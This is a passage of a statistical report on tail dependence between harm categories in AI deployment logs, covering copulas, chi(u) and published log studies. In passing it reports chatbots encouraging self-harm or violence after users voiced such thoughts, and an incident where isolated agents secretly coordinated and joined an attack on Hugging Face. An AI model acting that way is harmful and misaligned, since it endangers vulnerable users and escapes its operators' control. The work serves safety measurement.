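# Tail dependence between harm categories in AI deployment logs

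## The question and the concepts it needs

Tail dependence is the tendency of two or more quantities to reach extreme values together. Statisticians measure it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare and very large observations, and have applied it to things such as storms, floods and financial losses. A similar problem arises when a company scores its deployment log, the stored record of real use of an AI model, usually as conversations or agent runs, for several kinds of harm. Its safety team finds severe cases of self-harm and of delusion, and wants to know how often the same conversation is a severe case of both.

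Separate rates for each harm show almost nothing about how often the harms occur together. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.03% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that some messages show more than one type of risk, but it gives no figure. The published rates are consistent with very different amounts of overlap. If the two signs were unrelated, about 1.5 messages in ten million would show both. If every message with signs of emotional attachment also showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, the number would be 3,000 in ten million.

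No published study appears to have estimated the tail dependence between harm categories in a frontier model's logs. This report must therefore draw on log studies with other aims, related measurements on language models, statistical theory and worked calculations.

### A log of ten conversations

A harm category is a kind of harm that is scored separately. A severity score is a number or ordered level for how bad a conversation is in that category. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of several scales. The invented log below uses finer scores. The number in brackets is the score's rank within its column, where 10 is the worst.

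| Conversation | Self-harm (0 to 100) | Delusion (0 to 1) | Emotional reliance (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1) | 0.03 (3) | 4 (1) |
| 2 | 2 (2) | 0.04 (4) | 7 (2) |
| 3 | 3 (3) | 0.01 (1) | 11 (3) |
| 4 | 5 (4) | 0.02 (2) | 16 (4) |
| 5 | 8 (5) | 0.06 (5) | 22 (5) |
| 6 | 12 (6) | 0.09 (6) | 28 (6) |
| 7 | 19 (7) | 0.12 (7) | 55 (9) |
| 8 | 31 (8) | 0.20 (8) | 60 (10) |
| 9 | 74 (9) | 0.81 (9) | 35 (7) |
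| 10 | 92 (10) | 0.97 (10) | 41 (8) |

A category's margin is the distribution of the scores in its column alone. Suppose the team sets a threshold in each column so that two of the ten conversations score above it. Those two conversations are the category's exceedances. Conversations 9 and 10 are the exceedances for both self-harm and delusion, and 7 and 8 are the exceedances for emotional reliance. A joint extreme is a conversation that is an exceedance in two or more categories. Self-harm and delusion have two joint extremes here, and self-harm and emotional reliance have none.

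### Why correlation does not answer the question

A correlation coefficient is the usual way to describe how two columns move together. Spearman's version, which works on ranks, is 0.90 both for self-harm and delusion and for self-harm and emotional reliance. In each pair, four conversations differ by two places in the rankings, and the formula gives those differences the same weight wherever they occur. They occur among the four mildest conversations for delusion, but among the four worst, which are the ones the safety team is looking at, for emotional reliance.

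In a real log, everyday cases far outnumber severe ones. If one conversation in a thousand is severe in each of two categories, the same conversations are severe in both, and the scores are otherwise unrelated, Spearman's coefficient is about 0.003. An analyst who saw that number would call the categories unrelated and miss that their severe cases always occur together.

Work on financial risk reached the same conclusion some time ago. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* treats the correlation coefficient as adequate only for events of moderate size, and only for elliptical distributions. Naveau and Segers (2024) also point out in *Multivariate extreme value theory* that when scores have heavy tails, the averages used to calculate a covariance may not exist.

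An obvious fix is to compute the correlation among only the bad cases. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, did this for test prompts rather than a log. They gave eleven models 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three language models judge the answers for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability. The rank correlation, averaged over the six pairs of harm scores, ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 across models. Among the 5% of prompts with the highest total risk, it fell to between 0.01 and 0.48, which Abhishek and colleagues interpreted as approximate independence in the tail.

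That reading doesn't follow, because the slice contains only prompts with high total scores. A prompt with a low bias score can be there only if it scored high on something else, so selection alone pushes the correlations down. For example, if four independent scores each have an exponential distribution and we keep the top 5% by their sum, the linear correlation between any two scores in that slice is about −0.29. The SHARP scores have other distributions, so −0.29 is not an exact benchmark for them, but a correlation near zero in such a slice may well indicate positive dependence. More generally, a correlation computed on large events changes with the rule used to select them, even when the underlying correlation stays fixed, as *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* also describes.

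### Ranks and copulas

Counting joint extremes avoids this, but the thresholds must mean the same thing in every category, and thresholds on raw scores don't. In the table, a delusion score of 0.20 and an emotional reliance score of 41 can be compared only by rank, and each is the third worst in its column.

So the first step is to replace each score by its rank divided by the number of conversations. The self-harm score of 92 becomes 1.0, the 74 becomes 0.9 and the 31 becomes 0.8. Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł (2014), in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence*, recommend this as a simple and robust method when the true margins are unknown. The result stays the same if a team switches to a classifier that stretches the scale but keeps the order.

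Converting scores to ranks also discards information about severity. The jump from 31 to 74 in the self-harm column may be the difference between a sad conversation and an emergency, but it becomes a difference of one rank. The top thousandth of one category may also contain catastrophes while the top thousandth of another contains nuisances. The marginal distributions hold this information, so a team has to keep them and use them when interpreting the results.

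What remains after the ranking is the copula: the part of a joint distribution that tells how positions in one ranking go together with positions in another. In the small log it corresponds to the list of rank pairs, such as (9, 9) and (10, 10) for self-harm and delusion. Formally, let X and Y be the scores in two categories and F and G their margins, so that F(x) is the share of conversations scoring x or less in the first category. Sklar's theorem, which Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2024), in *Asymptotic Independence in Higher Dimensions and Its Implications on Risk Management*, use as their starting point, states that some copula C satisfies

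P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

If the margins are continuous, there is only one such C, and it describes all the dependence between the two categories. A four-level scale like the one Sharma and colleagues use doesn't meet this condition. It produces huge numbers of ties, and the rank of a tied conversation is partly arbitrary.

### chi(u), chi and the two classes

Write U = F(X) and V = G(Y) for the two scores after the change to ranks. Both now run evenly from 0 to 1. For a threshold u between 0 and 1, define

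chi(u) = P(V > u | U > u) = P(U > u and V > u) / (1 − u).

chi(u) is the probability that a conversation is an exceedance in one category, given that it is an exceedance in the other. The order of the categories doesn't matter, because both have the same share of exceedances, 1 − u. In the invented log, chi(0.8) is 1 for self-harm and delusion, but 0 for self-harm and emotional reliance, although correlation does not distinguish these two pairs. For two independent categories, chi(u) equals 1 − u, so it is 0.001 at the top thousandth (u = 0.999).

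The measure chi, without the u, is what chi(u) approaches as the threshold rises towards the very worst cases:

chi = limit of chi(u) as u approaches 1.

Pairs of categories fall into two classes, depending on the value of chi. *A Geometric Framework for the Bayesian Estimation of Joint Environmental Extremes* (Majumder and Murphy-Barltrop, 2026) gives the standard definitions. If chi is above 0, the pair is asymptotically dependent, and the share of one category's extremes that are also extreme in the other approaches a fixed value as the threshold for an extreme rises. With chi at 0.2, about 200 of the worst 1,000 conversations in one category are also among the worst 1,000 in the other, and about 20 of the worst 100 are also among the other's worst 100. If chi equals 0, the pair is asymptotically independent, and the share shrinks towards zero. Naveau and Segers give the example of heavy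 rain from convective storms, which are local, so a downpour in one place seldom coincides with one far away.

How fast the share shrinks is a separate matter, and chi contains no information about it. (A second number does: eta, the coefficient of tail dependence.)

### Sibuya's result

Two categories can be strongly correlated and still be asymptotically independent, despite what the name suggests. *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (Sibuya, 1960) showed that two jointly normal variables are asymptotically independent at any correlation below 1, even 0.99.

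An example with a correlation of 0.8 shows why. Both variables are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the first takes the value x, the second has mean 0.8x and standard deviation 0.6. To be as extreme as the first, the second has to lie 0.2x above its own mean, or x/3 standard deviations. That is one standard deviation at x = 3, which is common, but two at x = 6 and ten at x = 30. The number of standard deviations required grows without bound, so chi is 0.

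Chi(u) falls slowly, though. For the same pair, it is 0.56 at the top tenth, 0.38 at the top hundredth, 0.26 at the top thousandth and 0.19 at the top ten-thousandth. In a log of ten million conversations, the worst ten-thousandth in each category contains 1,000 conversations, and about 190 of them would be in both groups. Under exact independence, the average would be 0.1. The counts differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, even though the two cases have the same chi and belong to the same class.

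*Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) examines insurance claims in different lines of business and finds that they are probably asymptotically independent, but that their positive dependence at finite levels is too large to neglect. Insurers pay claims at finite levels, and safety teams likewise work with logs that never reach the limit that asymptotic independence describes.

The team also cannot infer the class from the correlation. Majumder and Murphy-Barltrop classify the copula of the Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, as asymptotically dependent. Two pairs of harm categories could have the same correlation and look similar across everyday conversations, yet belong to different classes.

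### Four ways the label could hide joint failures

If a team reports that its harm categories are asymptotically independent, severe joint failures could still be in the log, or ahead of it, for any of these reasons:

1. Someone reads the label as plain independence, a slip that *Modeling high and low extremes with a novel dynamic spatio-temporal model* (2025) invites when it glosses chi = 0 as extremes that are "essentially unrelated".
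2. First-order measures, such as chi and the angular measure (the limiting distribution of each category's share of the total among the most extreme conversations), discard the region where both scores are high once chi is 0, so they cannot show how much dependence is left there, as Kiriliouk and colleagues warn.
3. The team checks every pair of categories and stops, although Das and Fasen-Hartmann construct three variables that pass every pairwise check and in which any two extremes always bring the third along.
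4. A shared cause, meaning one event or condition that pushes several harm categories to their extremes together, is so rare that the log contains no case of it.

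## What published logs report about harms that occur together

Two harm categories divide the conversations in a log into four groups: severe in both, severe only in the first, severe only in the second, and severe in neither. Published log studies mostly give the total for each category. Those totals set upper and lower limits on how many conversations are severe in both, but for rare harms the limits are very far apart.

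### What the separate rates allow

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025 to look for three ways an assistant could weaken a person's judgment. In reality distortion, the user may form false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms their story about being followed. In value judgment distortion, the user lets Claude make moral judgments for them. In action distortion, the user lets Claude make personal decisions for them, for example by sending a partner messages exactly as Claude wrote them. The study measures the potential for these harms because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards.

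A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from none to severe on the three distortions and on four "amplifying factors" that may make the distortions more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and treating it as an authority.

Reality distortion was severe in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140 in this sample. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of roughly 1 in 2,100 for severe value judgment distortion (about 710 conversations) and 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion (about 250).

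How many conversations are severe in both reality and action distortion? If the two were unrelated, we could multiply the rates:

1,499,397 × 0.00076 × 1/6,000 ≈ 0.2.

A sample like this would then usually contain no conversation with both severe action distortion and severe reality distortion. But the published rates would be the same if every conversation with severe action distortion also had severe reality distortion, in which case the sample would contain 250 conversations with both.

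The same reasoning works for any pair. If a share p of conversations is severe in one category and a share q in the other, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share severe in both ≤ min(p, q).

The upper limit holds because the overlap can't be larger than the smaller group. The lower limit is above zero only if p and q add up to more than 1, which never happens with rare harms. Tightening either limit requires information about the copula, because for each one there is a copula that reaches it.

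If two harms have separate rates p and q, they would occur together at a rate of p × q if they were independent, and the highest possible joint rate is 1/max(p, q) times that. For reality and action distortion, this factor is about 1,300. If each harm occurred in one conversation in a million, the factor would be a million. So the rarer the harms are, the less we can infer about their overlap from their separate rates, even with a larger sample.

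OpenAI's figures from October 2025 have the same problem. Besides the message rates, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, according to a press report that Sharma and colleagues cite. For 800 million users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000.

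The table gives the overlap for each pair, calculated from the published rates and counts. The floor is zero in every row.

| Pair | Overlap if unrelated | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude conversations, severe** | | |
| Reality and value judgment distortion | 0.5 | 710 |
| Reality and action distortion | 0.2 | 250 |
| Value judgment and action distortion | 0.1 | 250 |
| **Claude conversations, moderate or severe** | | |
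| Reality and value judgment distortion | 38 | 7,200 |
| Reality and action distortion | 63 | 7,200 |
| Value judgment and action distortion | 69 | 7,883 |
| **ChatGPT users in one week** | | |
| Suicidal planning and emotional attachment | 1,800 | 1,200,000 |
| Suicidal planning and psychosis or mania | 840 | 560,000 |
| Emotional attachment and psychosis or mania | 840 | 560,000 |

A company staffing a response for ChatGPT users who are both suicidal and heavily attached to the product could plan for 1,800 people or for more than a million.

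The two rates in the first ChatGPT pair are equal, so the share of suicidal users who are also attached is the same as the share of attached users who are also suicidal. If each label marks the top 0.15% of some underlying score, that share is chi(0.9985) from the previous section. Under independence it would be 0.0015, but the published rates are consistent with any value from 0 to 1. In the Claude ratings, the rates are unequal, so the two conditional probabilities can differ. If all 250 conversations with severe action distortion also had severe reality distortion, the probability of severe reality distortion given severe action distortion would be 1, but the reverse probability would be only 0.22, because many more conversations were rated severe for reality distortion.

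The ChatGPT rows also count people over a week, so someone who talks about suicide on Monday and about loving ChatGPT on Thursday is in the overlap even if no single conversation contains both.

Publishing the share of conversations that are at least moderate in any of the three distortions could narrow the range of possible overlap a lot. The three counts, 7,200, 7,883 and 13,172, add up to 28,255. The combined share would be 1.88% of the sample if no conversation appeared in more than one count, and 0.88% if the two smaller groups lay entirely inside the largest. Subtracting the true combined count from 28,255 would give the number of conversations in exactly two groups plus twice the number in all three. Sharma and colleagues plot the combined share for each topic of conversation (about 8% for relationships and lifestyle), so anyone who also had the three separate rates for a topic could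 work out the overlap by the same subtraction.

### Signs that the overlap is larger than chance

OpenAI's footnote on overlap gives self-harm together with emotional reliance as its example, so at least these two sometimes occur together. The Claude study has better evidence, but it takes some work to find.

Sharma and colleagues had a model describe the conversations at each severity level of each scale, grouped similar descriptions and had the model summarise each group. One group with severe reliance consists of people in acute suicidal crises who refuse to call any crisis line and keep Claude as their only contact. The study also uses acute crisis as its example of severe vulnerability, so most of these conversations should be severe on both scales. Severe reliance occurs in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300. If the two were independent, about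 two conversations in the whole sample would have both. The reliance scale has 70 groups made from 3,850 conversations, an average of 55 each. Even if this group is only a quarter of the average size, the overlap is about seven times what independence predicts.

This is a rough inference. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts, and some members of the group may have a lower vulnerability rating than the group's description suggests. Still, the error would have to be large to reduce the overlap to two.

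Part of such an overlap may come from the definitions. Another group of people with severe reliance treat the AI as a spouse and say they can't live without it, which is close to the study's definition of severe attachment. The distortion scales have a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues list diagnoses such as "he is clearly a narcissist" as a form of reality distortion, and their value judgment examples include Claude calling a user's partner narcissistic. They acknowledge that character judgments can fall under either heading. A single sentence could therefore raise both scores, and a safety team would want to know whether it had counted one harm twice.

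The study's most systematic evidence is a set of charts showing how often conversations have at least one moderate or severe distortion at each level of each amplifying factor. The rate mostly rises with every step from none to severe, most clearly for vulnerability and reliance. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude wrote. Among conversations with at least a moderate distortion, these signs become more common as each factor becomes more severe, with the largest associations for attachment and for treating the AI as an authority.

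These charts are good evidence of positive dependence, but they don't show whether the categories are asymptotically dependent. They raise the level of the factor but keep the threshold for the distortion fixed, so we would expect them to rise at every step in either case. For example, the normal pair with a correlation of 0.8 from the previous section has a chi of 0. Yet the probability that the second variable is in its top hundredth is 22% when the first is just at its own top hundredth, 55% when the first is 3 standard deviations above its mean and 93% when it is 4 above. When both thresholds rise together, as they do in chi(u), the probability falls.

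The charts also combine the three types of distortion, and moderate cases with severe ones. A steep rise could come entirely from moderate action distortion, the most common of the six combinations. Severe cases could follow a different pattern that the charts would not show.

Some of the dependence comes from what people talk about and doesn't require one harm to lead to another. Software development makes up about 40% of the conversations and has almost no disempowerment potential. In a log that mixes coding with conversations about relationships, the harms will occur together more often than chance because both are nearly absent from the coding conversations. The screening step shows how much this can matter. If reality and action distortion were unrelated among the 110,233 conversations that passed the screen, we would expect about 2.6 conversations to have both (1,140 × 250 / 110,233),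 almost 14 times the 0.2 we calculated from the whole sample.

The choice between the two baselines depends on what the team wants to know. The number of people who need help is the same whether or not the topic explains why the harms occur together. To learn whether delusional conversations tend to turn into suicidal ones, the team should compare conversations that could plausibly have become delusional or suicidal.

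Harms can also rise together over time. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe distortions and amplifying factors both became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. These trends don't show how often the two occurred in the same conversation, since both rates can rise even if no conversation contains both. Users chose which conversations to rate, and Anthropic thinks the ratings over-represent both very good and very bad ones.

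### Counting codes message by message

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) measured co-occurrence directly in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. They developed 28 codes from reading the logs, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A Gemini model scored how strongly each message showed a code, from 0 to 10. The researchers then converted the scores to yes or no, with a cutoff of 7 for most codes and 9 for the ones about harm.

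Each time code X appears, the researchers check whether code Y appears at least once in the next three messages. They compare how often it does with a baseline of 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the share of all messages with code Y. The baseline is the probability of seeing Y at least once in three messages if it were scattered at random.

After a user expresses romantic interest, the chatbot is "7.4x more likely" to express romantic interest within three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it is sentient. These multipliers must be odds ratios, because the chatbot expresses romantic interest in 45,086 messages, a baseline of about 31%, and a probability 7.4 times as high would exceed 100%.

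By contrast, the odds that a user makes a delusional statement within three messages after expressing romantic interest are only 0.4 times the baseline. Moore and colleagues noticed two kinds of user in the logs, which could explain the low number. Some became attached to the chatbot as a research partner and believed they had discovered fantastic technologies, while others had a romantic relationship with it. Yet romantic interest and delusion often appear in the same person's log, since 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in more than four messages and every log contains delusional material.

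The results for suicide and violence are more alarming. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and two of the researchers checked all of them by hand. In 9.9% of these cases (about 7), the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm within the next three messages. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages, and the chatbot went on to encourage or facilitate violence in 33.3% of these cases (about 28). The paper gives this figure as 17% elsewhere, probably by mistake, because 16.7% is its figure for how often the chatbot discouraged violence. The baseline rates for the two chatbot codes are around 0.08% and 0.14%, so both increases are more than a hundredfold.

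Two things weaken these numbers as evidence about joint extremes. First, a chatbot can hardly encourage violence when nobody has brought it up, so a user's violent thought and the chatbot's encouragement are nearly a single event. A safety team would learn more from pairs that could occur separately, such as violent thoughts and romantic attachment. Second, human annotators in a validation sample agreed with the model on only 3 of the 10 messages it had marked as facilitating violence, and on 3 of the 10 it had marked as facilitating self-harm. The model is probably more accurate right after a user has mentioned violence, but some of the 28 cases are likely to be mistakes.

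The scores are also of limited use for studying tails because they measure how clearly a message matches a code. A mild remark that clearly matches can get a 10, while a veiled reference to a suicide plan can get a 5. So even the original 0 to 10 scores, before the cutoff, would not rank the messages by severity.

#### Why the sample cannot give population rates

Moore and colleagues recruited people through journalists, a support organisation and a survey about harm from chatbots, and they excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Every log in the sample therefore shows signs of delusion, so every suicidal user in the sample is also delusional. This would be true even if suicidal thoughts and delusions were unrelated among chatbot users in general. To measure dependence, we would need to know how common suicidal thoughts are among users without delusions, and the sample has no such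 users.

The logs also can't show how often such cases arise. The same 19 people could have come forward whether one user in a thousand had an experience like theirs or one in a million did. Weighting the sample to estimate the rate would require knowing how likely people with each combination of harms are to volunteer, which nobody knows. People with several harms may well be more likely to volunteer, since families and journalists notice those cases, so the sample may overrepresent them.

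A ratio based on hundreds of thousands of messages can also, in effect, describe only a handful of people. Two users supplied 48% of all messages. Only three users expressed suicidal thoughts in more than four messages, and only two expressed violent thoughts in more than four.

The sample does show that catastrophic harms can occur together. One user believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, felt watched, was in love with the chatbot and concluded that OpenAI's employees had to be killed. The user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Delusion, romantic attachment, violent intent and self-harm were all extreme in this one log, and they appear to have been connected, since the violent intent followed from the delusion. A random sample of ordinary users would have to be very large to contain a case like this, so such logs are worth collecting even though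 they can't be used to estimate a rate.

### No direct estimate so far

No published study appears to score each conversation in a deployment log for at least two harms and report how the share of joint extremes changes as the thresholds rise. A company could have done this internally.

The closest published work is Abhishek and colleagues' test of eleven models, whose tail correlations the previous section discussed. It has the right kind of data, but the answers are single replies to test prompts, and the worst 5% is only 45 prompts per model. Abhishek and colleagues took the low correlations among those prompts as support for their method of combining harms "without requiring explicit copula modeling". Given the selection effect described earlier, a copula would still be worth estimating.

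Other work on rare failures estimates how likely harmful outputs are, rather than how often different harms occur together. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, offers an efficient method for estimating the probability that a model produces harmful outputs. Better estimates would improve the margins, but the table above shows that little about overlap can be inferred from the margins.

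Public collections of chats could provide a first estimate without any company's help. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain about a million real conversations with language models, with moderation scores for separate categories such as violence and self-harm. A million conversations are enough to distinguish a chi(u) of 0.2 at the top thousandth from independence, since 200 conversations would be expected to score in the top thousandth for both categories if chi(u) were 0.2, and only one if the categories were independent. Interpreting the result would be harder, because moderation scores measure what the text contains and not whether anyone was harmed. A violent story in which a character kills himself could score near the top in both categories.

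The companies have better data, and at least one has already done most of the work needed to count harms that occur together. In the Claude study, Opus 4.5 used all seven scales to rate every conversation that passed the screen. Counting the conversations that are severe on both scales, for each of the 21 pairs, would require no new ratings and no access to what users wrote. It would give the actual number for reality and action distortion, which is now known only to be between 0 and 250.

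## Preparing the log so that joint extremes mean something

Before a company counts the conversations that are severe in two categories, it has to decide what each row of the log represents, which harms to score separately and what the scores should measure. It also needs to know which conversations were never logged and how often the scores are wrong. A poor choice can change the measured overlap tenfold or more, even if users and models behave the same.

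### What counts as one case

A row of the log can stand for a message, a conversation, everything a user did in a week, or an incident. Two harms can count as a joint extreme only if they are in the same row. If someone describes a delusion in one message and a suicide plan three messages later, the conversation is a joint extreme but neither message is.

Small units, such as a single exchange, suit tools that have to react immediately. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that sends each user message and the chatbot's reply to a second model, which checks them for fourteen categories of harm during the conversation. To find joint extremes in such output, a team would have to combine the turns in each conversation, for example by taking the highest score in each category.

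Taking each conversation's highest score in each category can make unrelated categories look dependent, because a long conversation has more chances to score high in both. Suppose that 90% of conversations have 5 messages and 10% have 100, and that every message has the same tiny probability of being severe in each of two unrelated categories. Conversations that are severe in both would then be almost five times as common as we would expect from multiplying the two categories' rates. The excess disappears if the team compares only conversations of similar length.

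For chatbots, the conversation is usually a sensible unit, since a reviewer can read it as a whole. A user-week is better for harms that build up over several days, such as emotional reliance.

Logs of agents need more care, because one event can involve many agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, in an incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each of a single agent run, so one event can fill hundreds of rows.

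Counting each run from one attack separately can inflate chi(u). In an invented log of a million agent runs, scored for cyber intrusion and for deception, the top thousandth of each category contains 1,000 runs. If 700 runs from a single attack are in both groups, chi(0.999) is at least 0.7, even if the two harms are unrelated everywhere else. If the team merges the attack into one row, about two joint extremes remain (the attack and one that occurs by chance), and chi(0.999) is about 0.002. An analyst who kept the 700 rows would also count one observation 700 times and think the evidence was overwhelming.

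When a river stays above its flood mark for three days, hydrologists count one flood, a step they call declustering. A team could do the same with an agent log by merging runs that attack the same target or share a communication channel within a few days. Merging all of a day's runs into one row would go too far, because almost every row would then contain almost every harm.

A simple check is to recalculate chi(u) without the largest incident or the heaviest user. If the value drops sharply, the unit is too small.

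### Which harms to score separately

Labels can overlap by definition, as two of the distortion scales in the Claude study do. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) includes an early table of correlations between 19 harm categories, based on 265,000 pairs of questions and model answers. The correlation between economic crime and white-collar crime is 0.55. When two labels are rare and equally common, their correlation is close to the share of cases with one label that also have the other, so 0.55 would mean a little over half of the white-collar crimes are also labelled as economic crimes. Ji and colleagues attribute this to overlap in the real world, but the definitions must contribute too, since much white-collar crime is economic crime.

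Most of the other correlations in the table are low or negative. This may be a result of how the dataset was built, though Ji and colleagues take it as a sign that the categories separate different harms well. They generated the prompts for each category independently. If every unsafe answer had exactly one of 19 equally common labels, the correlation between any two labels among the unsafe answers would be −1/18, or about −0.06, no matter how often the harms occur together in real use.

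Overlap between category definitions is most misleading when it affects only the severe cases. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,341 texts in Singapore's variety of English for six categories, allowing several labels per text. They classed derogatory statements about a protected group as level 1 hate and explicit calls for harm as level 2. Level 2 hate and physical violence overlap more than any other pair of labels, as the definition of level 2 more or less guarantees, while level 1 hate is among the most independent labels. An analyst who raised the threshold for hate would see the share of violent texts rise and could easily mistake this for tail dependence.

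Converting labels from one scheme to another can also create joint extremes. Chua and colleagues translate the labels of eleven moderation systems into their own categories, and some single labels become two. For example, OpenAI's "hate/threatening" becomes severe hate plus violence. If a company converted its old logs this way, every entry labeled "hate/threatening" would become a joint extreme.

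Recent schemes have many more labels. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses 996 labels on three levels, and a text can have several. Two of its 16 top-level categories are "weapons of mass destruction" and "biological, medical and environmental harm", and a request for help with a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. A team can check 16 definitions for overlap by hand, but the 126 categories on the next level form 7,875 pairs, too many to check that way.

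A quicker test uses the conversations themselves. The extension that Elangovan and colleagues built highlights the passage that supports each label. If a log stores these passages, the team can check whether the same sentence accounts for both scores in the joint extremes for a pair of categories. If it usually does, the team should merge the categories or define them more narrowly.

The opposite mistake is to allow only one label per sample. For the training data of *GLiGuard* (2026), a safety classifier, GPT-4.1 assigned each unsafe sample one of 14 harm categories. A single label is convenient when every case has to go to one team of reviewers, but it makes chi(u) 0 for every pair of categories at every threshold, because it cannot record a joint extreme.

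A dataset can have no overlap between harm categories even if its labeling scheme allows several labels per item. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), annotators wrote 1,250 prompts to fit four harm categories and four severity levels, then rated every prompt in all four categories. They rated 329 prompts harmful for hate, 106 for self-harm, 189 for sexual content and 230 for violence. These add up to 854, which is exactly the number of prompts that are harmful in any category, so no prompt is harmful in more than one. But the models' 141 harmful answers to these prompts have 146 harmful labels between them, so a few answers are harmful in more than one category.

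Anyone can repeat this sum on another dataset. If the category counts add up exactly to the number of harmful cases, the scheme or the collection has excluded joint harms.

### What the scores measure

Many classifiers output a confidence score, not a severity score, and the scores in Moore and colleagues' study of delusional spirals had the same weakness. Stepanov and Smechov's model, for example, labels a text as safe or unsafe and gives a confidence score for that label.

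Using confidence as a measure of severity adds noise and can also make harm categories look more dependent in the tail than they are. People who write bluntly are easy to classify in every category, so blunt wording can raise all the confidence scores together. The highest scores for self-harm and for violence may then coincide because the same users write bluntly. To check whether the scores track severity, a team could ask people to rank the 200 highest-scoring conversations in a category by severity. If that ranking is only weakly related to the ranking by score, the scores are not suitable for studying the tail.

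A company can instead ask a language model to rate severity directly, but the ratings then depend on how the model is set up as a judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and found that changing only the rating scale could shift the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade the same 977 school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average scores of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, although all twelve correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56).

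Using ranks removes such differences in level, as long as one judge with one set of instructions scores the whole log, but judges can still disagree about which conversations are the worst. With correlations of around 0.5, two judges could put quite different conversations in the top thousandth.

### Ties and ordered labels

Ranks also fail when many conversations share the highest score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that model judges give inflated scores that cluster near the top of the scale and often tie. Those judges rated answer quality, but a harm scale with a ceiling can have the same problem.

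Suppose a judge scores a million conversations and gives the same 5,000 a 10 out of 10 for both self-harm and delusion. To look at the top thousandth, the team has to choose 1,000 of those 5,000 for each category. If it breaks the ties at random, separately for each category, about 200 conversations end up in both groups and chi(0.999) is 0.2. For the top ten-thousandth, the same procedure gives 0.02. This looks like asymptotic independence, with the share of joint extremes shrinking in proportion to the size of the tail. But if the software breaks ties by position in the file, it picks the same conversations for both categories, and chi(u) is 1 at both thresholds.

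The scores don't support either answer, because they don't show which of the 5,000 conversations are worst. The highest usable threshold here is u = 0.995, where the ties begin. To use a higher one, the team would have to rescore the 5,000 conversations on a finer scale or compare them in pairs. Averaging several runs of the same judge also breaks the ties, but Sunkavalli found that repetition makes scores more stable without making them more accurate. Ties like these are easy to spot by counting the distinct values among the highest thousand scores.

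Ordered labels such as none, mild, moderate and severe are an extreme case of ties, and they don't determine a unique copula. A four-level scale has three cutoffs, so two such scales fix the copula at nine points, while two yes/no labels fix it at one. In either case, infinitely many copulas have the same values at those points.

A team can still calculate several useful things from such labels:

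- the share of severe cases in one category that are also severe in the other, in both directions
- the number of joint extremes compared with the number expected under independence
- whether the conditional share falls between "moderate or worse" and "severe", if the scale has these levels

Labels that end at "severe" can't be used to calculate chi, because chi depends on what happens beyond that level. For instance, suppose two yes/no labels each mark the worst hundredth of conversations, and 38% of the conversations with one label also have the other. The normal pair with a correlation of 0.8 described earlier has this overlap, which falls to 19% for the worst ten-thousandth. But the same 38% could also come from a common event that makes both harms equally extreme in about 38% of severe cases, with chance accounting for the rest of the overlap. The overlap would then stay near 38% however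 high the threshold. The labels fit both explanations, even though the two belong to different classes of tail dependence.

Statisticians often summarise ordered labels with a polychoric correlation, which treats each label as a coarse reading of a hidden normal variable. This may be reasonable for everyday levels of severity, but because of Sibuya's result, it means assuming from the outset that the extremes are asymptotically independent.

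Judges can also differ in how often they apply a label. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models mark answers as accurate or not, leniency differed between models by up to 56.1 percentage points. One judge may therefore label the worst hundredth of cases "severe" and another only the worst thousandth, so a conditional share is hard to interpret without the rates of both labels.

### Conversations missing from the log

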